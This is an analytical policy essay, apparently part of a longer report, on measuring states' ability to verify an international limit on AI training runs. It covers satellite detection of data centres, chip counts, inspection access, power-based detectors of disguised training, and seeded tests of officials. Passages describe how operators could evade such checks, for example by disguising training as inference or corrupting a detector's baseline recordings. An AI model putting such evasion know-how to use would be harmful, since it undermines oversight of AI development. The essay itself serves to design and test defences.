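Many more countries have received an AI readiness score than have investigated a shipment of chips. The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index* (2024) covers 174 economies and combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The 2024 *Government AI Readiness Index*, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, scored 188 governments on how well placed they were to use AI in public services. The *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is a long questionnaire that helps governments see how far they are from following UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), by a network of researchers, compares 138 countries on human rights and AI governance.

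| Tool | National strategies | Laws and regulation | Skills and training | Checks that officials have made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | Not a main measure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oxford Insights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| UNESCO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not as a score |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

The last of these comes closest to separating law from practice. It scores government frameworks and government actions separately, so a country that publishes an ethics policy and does nothing more can score well on frameworks and badly on actions. But an "action" can be a training course or a public consultation as well as an investigation.

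UNESCO's questionnaire produces a report with recommendations for each country instead of a ranking, so officials have less reason to write a strategy merely to gain points. It covers subjects such as schools, culture, data protection and internet access. The questionnaire was not designed to count AI chips, so a government could complete it without finding out how many are on its territory.

Assistance has much the same emphasis. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity-building that China had proposed. It mainly aims to help developing countries share in the benefits of AI through training, infrastructure and knowledge sharing. That is surely the more pressing need for most of these countries, but it means a state could receive a lot of AI assistance and rise in every index without learning anything about how to inspect a data centre.

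The IMF's first results show why readiness should not be taken as evidence of enforcement. Singapore ranked first and Denmark second. Singapore then spent more than a year trying to find out where a set of servers had gone, and Denmark still had no national supervisor in August 2026 for rules that had just taken effect. The index measures how well an economy could adopt AI, which both countries are likely to do well, so it was not wrong about either.

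## Measures that would show whether an assisted state can verify AI activity

AI readiness indices don't cover the tasks that a limit on AI training would give a government. The government would have to find the large data centres on its territory, check the chips that their operators declare, admit inspectors, detect undeclared uses of the chips, and act on what it learns. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way, into checking that declared uses of AI chips are what the operator says they are and checking that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

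Some of this could start soon, since Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need fairly little preparation. They expect that operators will be able to evade checks that rely on chips or attached sensors until researchers make much more progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of development.

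Suppose Tamarind's country has attracted several data centres since it passed its chemical weapons law. It has joined an agreement that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. With help from foreign lawyers and trainers, it has passed an AI law and set up an authority with twelve staff, so a count of laws would show the country as complete.

### Finding large data centres

Satellite images can reveal a big data centre by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that this works reliably above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. A site a tenth of that size has the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single image classifier, which detected every larger site in its sample and missed all four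 smaller ones. The paper adds that if an operator is trying to hide, nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Whether this is good enough depends on the treaty's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set training limits, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If each H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would need eight years to reach 10^27, so satellites would easily be adequate for that limit. But 1,000 chips could pass 10^24 in 29 days, in a building that looks like a supermarket from above.

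A reasonable measure is the share of independently identified sites that the state had already declared. The research group Epoch AI compiles such a list of sites from news, permits and satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and coverage is weaker for sites below 100 megawatts. For a small country, the treaty body would probably have to commission its own search.

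Suppose the authority in Tamarind's country has declared twelve sites above 10 megawatts. Outside analysts find nine, of which seven are on the authority's list, a score of 78%. The two lists also give a rough estimate of the total. The authority may know about 78% of all sites too, in which case there are about 15. Together the lists contain 14, so perhaps one site is missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations in this way, but the method assumes that a site missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. An operator who conceals a site from the authority will probably conceal it from the analysts too, so 15 is likely to be too low.

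Many assisted states have no large data centres, which makes this score zero out of zero. Recording it as 100% would be a mistake, because a state that had never looked for data centres would get the same result. Examiners could instead ask how the authority knows there are none. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the electricity company can see a constant 10-megawatt load, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also produce one. A small country might have 30 such customers, and officials could visit them all. For a state that declares no large data centres, a fair measure would be the share of these customers whose business the authority has confirmed.

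### Checking the declared chips

Counting chips requires no new technology. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), trade data can be analyzed now, and chip registries are feasible in the near term. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers methods for American export controls that could be running in about a year. In an on-site inspection, the company uploads its records, and inspectors then check the number of chips and their serial numbers against them.

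The measure is the number of chips accounted for, divided by the number that should be in the country. Suppose import records show that 40,000 chips arrived, and official documents show that 3,000 left and 1,000 were scrapped. The country should then have 36,000 chips. If operators' inventories list 34,200 of them, then 95% are accounted for. Malaysia cannot currently calculate this figure because it doesn't know who imports its chips.

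Even with a score of 95%, the 1,800 missing chips could pass the 10^24 limit in about 16 days, so the state should report the number missing as well as the percentage.

Inspectors can scan a random sample of chips. If 5% of the serial numbers on the inventories were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false number about 95% of the time. Inspectors should look in the racks for a sample of the chips listed in the inventory, to find any that are missing, and check a sample of the chips in the racks against the inventory, to find any that are undeclared.

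Inspectors also have to guard against deception. In 2026, American prosecutors indicted three men connected with the server company Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites the case as an example of how people can fake an inspection, because one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. The report recommends checking the credentials of everyone present against a list the company sends in advance.

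Remote checks could reduce the cost. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) includes an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had assessed five kinds of location check with two colleagues. They judged only ping-based checks and physical inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them.

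The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, told a congressman who sponsors the bill that it could implement them. Nvidia has not confirmed this publicly.

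Even a perfect location check offers little help while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship, as Avellar notes, and it doesn't show who is using the chips. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

### Admitting inspectors

Access is the easiest job to measure, since the inspectors can keep the log themselves. The share of requested visits that begin within a set number of days is a better measure than the average wait, which leaves out refusals. Suppose inspectors request ten visits in Tamarind's country. They get into seven sites within two days, wait 19 and 30 days for two others, and never get into the last. The median wait is two days at most, which looks excellent, but only 70% of the requested visits began within two days.

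The right deadline depends on how quickly the evidence could disappear. Moving 5,000 chips takes time, so two days' notice may be short enough for a count. An operator can stop a forbidden training run in seconds and delete the records soon afterwards, so checking how the chips are used requires much shorter notice or equipment already on site.

Unannounced audits matter for the same reason. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticizes the bill for listing "periodic" audits as one way to comply, because a company could move incriminating equipment before a predictable visit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound and also applies to treaties.

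Governments may see unannounced foreign inspectors as an affront to their sovereignty. A treaty can ease this concern by fixing the yearly number of visits, letting national officials accompany the inspectors, and listing grounds for refusal, such as a military site. The log would then count refusals on those grounds separately from other refusals. A government that refuses half of all visits on security grounds may be within its rights, but other members should know that nobody has checked those sites.

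The delay may also come from the data centre's operator rather than the government. Yi, Nie and colleagues assembled a dataset of 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. So in many countries a foreign company controls access. The log should record both when the government gave permission and when the operator granted access, because training national officials will help only with the government's part of the delay.

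### Noticing hidden or misdescribed use

An operator might declare that its chips are answering customers' questions (inference) while secretly using the chips to train a model. Detecting this is the hardest job with current tools.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work and had it flag anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

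The detector's weak point is the recordings of permitted work that set its alarm threshold, because someone has to make them on the operator's own machine. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the detector missed every instance of one kind of disguised training. It still raised no alarms on permitted work, so there was no visible sign of a problem.

Verifiers can test for such failures by running some training themselves and checking whether the detector flags it. This test exposed one broken detector, which flagged only 0.17% of known training when a working one flagged 100%. But it did not expose the detector with the 90 seconds of corrupted recordings, which still caught more than 99% of openly run training and missed only disguised training. Similarly, examiners who test human officials only with obvious planted violations could fail to notice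 that the officials miss disguised ones.

The experiment used one chip and a small model, and the operator didn't adapt its disguises to the detector. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a data centre that monitored 10,000 chips separately would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a practical system would have to combine the chips' signals.

One meter for a whole building avoids that problem. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for a cycle of about a second, in which chips training a model together draw more power while computing and less while exchanging results. The method found at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. At that rate, the twelve sites in Tamarind's country would produce about 35 false alarms a day. Over a full day of observation, the method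 caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If the authority judged each site once a day, it would have about four false alarms a year. In small-scale tests, an operator using the disguise needed 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model.

All of those detection rates come from simulated power data. Nobody has shown that the method works on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar pattern of power use can trigger false detections.

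Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for methods that look at the data itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would intercept all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, including customers' exchanges with AI models. A separate, dedicated cluster would examine the original data. Companies will want strong proof that a foreign government can't read the traffic. The device would make it harder to smuggle out a secretly trained model, but by itself it wouldn't stop anyone from training one.

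For the next few years, a twelve-person authority would mostly have to compare documents and talk to people. Avellar suggests checking a customer's declared use against its known line of business. Officials should visit a firm that says it runs a small translation service but rents 4,000 chips and runs them at full power for three months. Examiners can already test whether officials notice such mismatches.

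### Acting on findings

Avellar stresses that these methods detect violations but don't enforce anything, so someone has to investigate the findings. The measure is the share of findings that the authority closes with a correction or a penalty, excluding those that turn out to have an innocent explanation.

Suppose the authority in Tamarind's country records 30 findings in a year. Five have an innocent explanation. Of the other 25, operators correct 18, the authority penalises three, and four are still open after six months. The score is the share corrected or penalised, which is 21 out of 25, or 84%. The authority should publish corrections and penalties separately, because it could reach 100% by accepting an amended form from every firm it caught. An outside examiner could read a random sample of the closed files to check whether the missing chips were found.

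| Job | Numerator | Denominator | Main data source | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find data centres | Sites the state had already declared | Large sites that outsiders identified | Satellite images, permits, electricity records | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Check chips | Chips accounted for | Imports minus recorded exports and scrap | Import register, sellers' records, site counts | 34,200 of 36,000 (95%) |
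| Admit inspectors | Visits that began within two days | All visits requested, including refusals | Inspectors' log | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Notice wrong declarations | Planted discrepancies found | Planted discrepancies | Examiners' records | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Act on findings | Findings corrected or penalised within six months | Findings without an innocent explanation | Case files, with outside sampling | 21 of 25 (84%) |

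The last measure could put honest authorities at a disadvantage. An authority that looks harder will find more cases and leave more of them open, while one that records only easy cases can close them all. If donors cut an authority's budget after a bad year, it will learn to record less. Donors could instead fund the state on condition that it takes part in the tests and keeps full records, whatever its scores. That protection should cover the authority's own mistakes, but the authority must still tell the other members if a company trained a model above the limit, because they joined the agreement to get that information.

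### What 14 out of 20 shows

The fourth row of the table comes from a seeded test. Examiners plant 20 discrepancies over a year, with the minister's consent and legal protection for the companies that help. There are five of each kind: import figures that don't match the seller's invoices, serial numbers that belong to no actual chip, server halls missing from a site's declaration, and small, harmless training runs declared as inference. The authority finds 14 of the 20.

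Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 46% to 88%, so the authority may miss anywhere from about one in eight to about half of such discrepancies.

| Result | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 79% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 52% |

The result is still far more informative than the existence of the law, because it rules out the possibility that the authority finds almost nothing. Neither a statute nor a clean record could do that. The result is less useful for showing improvement. If the authority had more training and found 18 out of 20 the next year, a rise at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time even if the training had no effect. Pooling results across years, or across states that had taken the same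 course, would make real improvement easier to detect.

The detection rate for each method of cheating matters more than the average. Suppose the authority found all five false import figures, all five sets of false serial numbers, four of the five extra halls and none of the five disguised training runs. Its average would be 70%, but that would be no protection against a careful cheat, who would disguise a training run. Five cases are too few to be sure that the true detection rate for disguised runs is zero, but the treaty body would know that the authority needs help with detecting them more than it needs further customs training.

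Finding all 20 would have been good evidence that the authority catches at least five out of six discrepancies of these kinds. An authority that catches 86% of them would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 20. The test would not show whether the authority could find secret sites, because every planted case involved a company it already knew. It also would not show whether officials would pursue a minister's relative, or whether the authority would do as well after losing its three best analysts.

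The measure would also need a matching figure for false alarms, as in the OPCW's laboratory tests. Examiners could follow 20 accurate declarations through the office over the same period and count how many the officials wrongly challenged.

### Rehearsal, secrecy and cost

To keep officials from rehearsing, the examiners should send the cases at random times over the year and through ordinary channels, so that a planted import form arrives in the same pile as the real ones. The people who trained the officials shouldn't be the examiners, because they would have an interest in good results and might unconsciously plant the examples they had taught.

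Information about the tests would still leak, since the cooperating companies know about them. As a safeguard, the examiners could also recheck a random sample of the authority's ordinary files. If the authority catches 95% of planted discrepancies but the recheck finds a dozen real ones it missed, either officials know which cases are planted or the planted cases are too easy.

Publishing the breakdown would show smugglers that disguised training runs go unnoticed in Tamarind's country, but keeping everything confidential would leave the other members relying on the state's own account. A workable compromise would be to publish the number and dates of the tests and whether the state reached an agreed minimum overall. Accredited officials from other members could read the details, including companies' chip counts, in a secure room. The state should get the full results quickly so that it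 can fix the problems.

A year's tests would cost little by the standards of the industry. If each planted case took two examiners five days, 20 cases would take 200 working days, or $200,000 at $1,000 a day. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt, so a 10-megawatt site would cost about $380 million. The tests would cost roughly 0.05% of that, and a small fee on operators could pay for them. A state with no data centres would have no operators to charge, but it would need fewer tests, mostly of its customs service.

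Staff may be harder to find than money. Even the US export control bureau is struggling to enforce its existing checks, and Avellar proposes accrediting private auditors to carry out some of them. This could also help small states if the auditors don't work for the companies they inspect and examiners sometimes plant test cases to check the auditors' work.

### Whose ability to measure

These measures mostly assume that the state verifies AI activity itself, but some proposed agreements assign much of that work to others.

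The best reason to measure the state's own ability is that only its officials can search a warehouse, seize chips or prosecute a firm. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that national customs agencies inspect shipments, check them against a global chip registry and confiscate undeclared hardware. It warns that the registry could become merely symbolic without routine, credible verification. Officials could also use these skills to enforce domestic AI laws if the treaty collapsed. States could share some of the technical work, and IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop verification capacity together. If the aim is to measure the state's own ability, the seeded test and the record of action on findings matter most.

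A test of how well officials catch private importers would not reveal cheating by the government itself. Syria's national authority sent regular reports to The Hague while the government hid weapons.

This is the main reason to prefer an international inspectorate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, assigns verification to a technical body with its own inspectors. If that body can't be sure how chips are being used, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices keep checking that they stay off. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise holds that self-reporting can't replace external oversight. The International Atomic Energy Agency is an obvious precedent, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines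 how its methods might carry over to AI.

An inspectorate also suits small states, which could never hire enough specialists to recognise a training run from its power use. The state would need a liaison office, a law that lets inspectors in, and complete records. Its score would depend on how quickly it gave inspectors access, how accurate its declarations were and, where the treaty requires chips to be off, the share that inspectors confirmed were off. The examiners would still run seeded tests, but they would test the inspectorate instead of the state.

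Other researchers put more hope in remote and chip-based checks, which could run all day without depending on the effort or honesty of local officials. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that verifying compliance with rules on data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. In one scheme, that effort includes installing purpose-built hardware. CSET's cost simulations also support automation for the narrower task of locating chips.

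Here the useful measures would be the share of registered chips that answered a location check in the past day, the share of known training runs, including disguised ones, that the sensors flagged, and the rate of false alarms. They should also include hours of sensor downtime, since a violator would want the equipment to fail while it was breaking the rules. These figures would describe the equipment more than the state. They would also depend on everyone trusting the equipment, and a government that suspects an American chip of spying on it won't be reassured by a 99% response rate. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into chips.

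Each approach still needs someone to visit the site when an alarm sounds or a count comes up short, so access and follow-up are worth measuring under any of them. The weight given to the other measures should depend on the country. For a state that already runs frontier training projects, the main worry is the government itself, and its skill at catching smugglers matters less. For most assisted states, the more likely problem is a private firm that imports chips and loses track of them, deliberately or not. National officials are well placed to deal with that, and the counting methods already exist.

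Specialists' own detectors still miss some disguised training runs, so it makes less sense to expect twelve officials in Tamarind's country to recognise them. An inspectorate or a shared technical centre could do this instead, and examiners would then test that body on disguised runs. The authority's own test would no longer include the five disguised runs, and the authority would score 14 out of 15.
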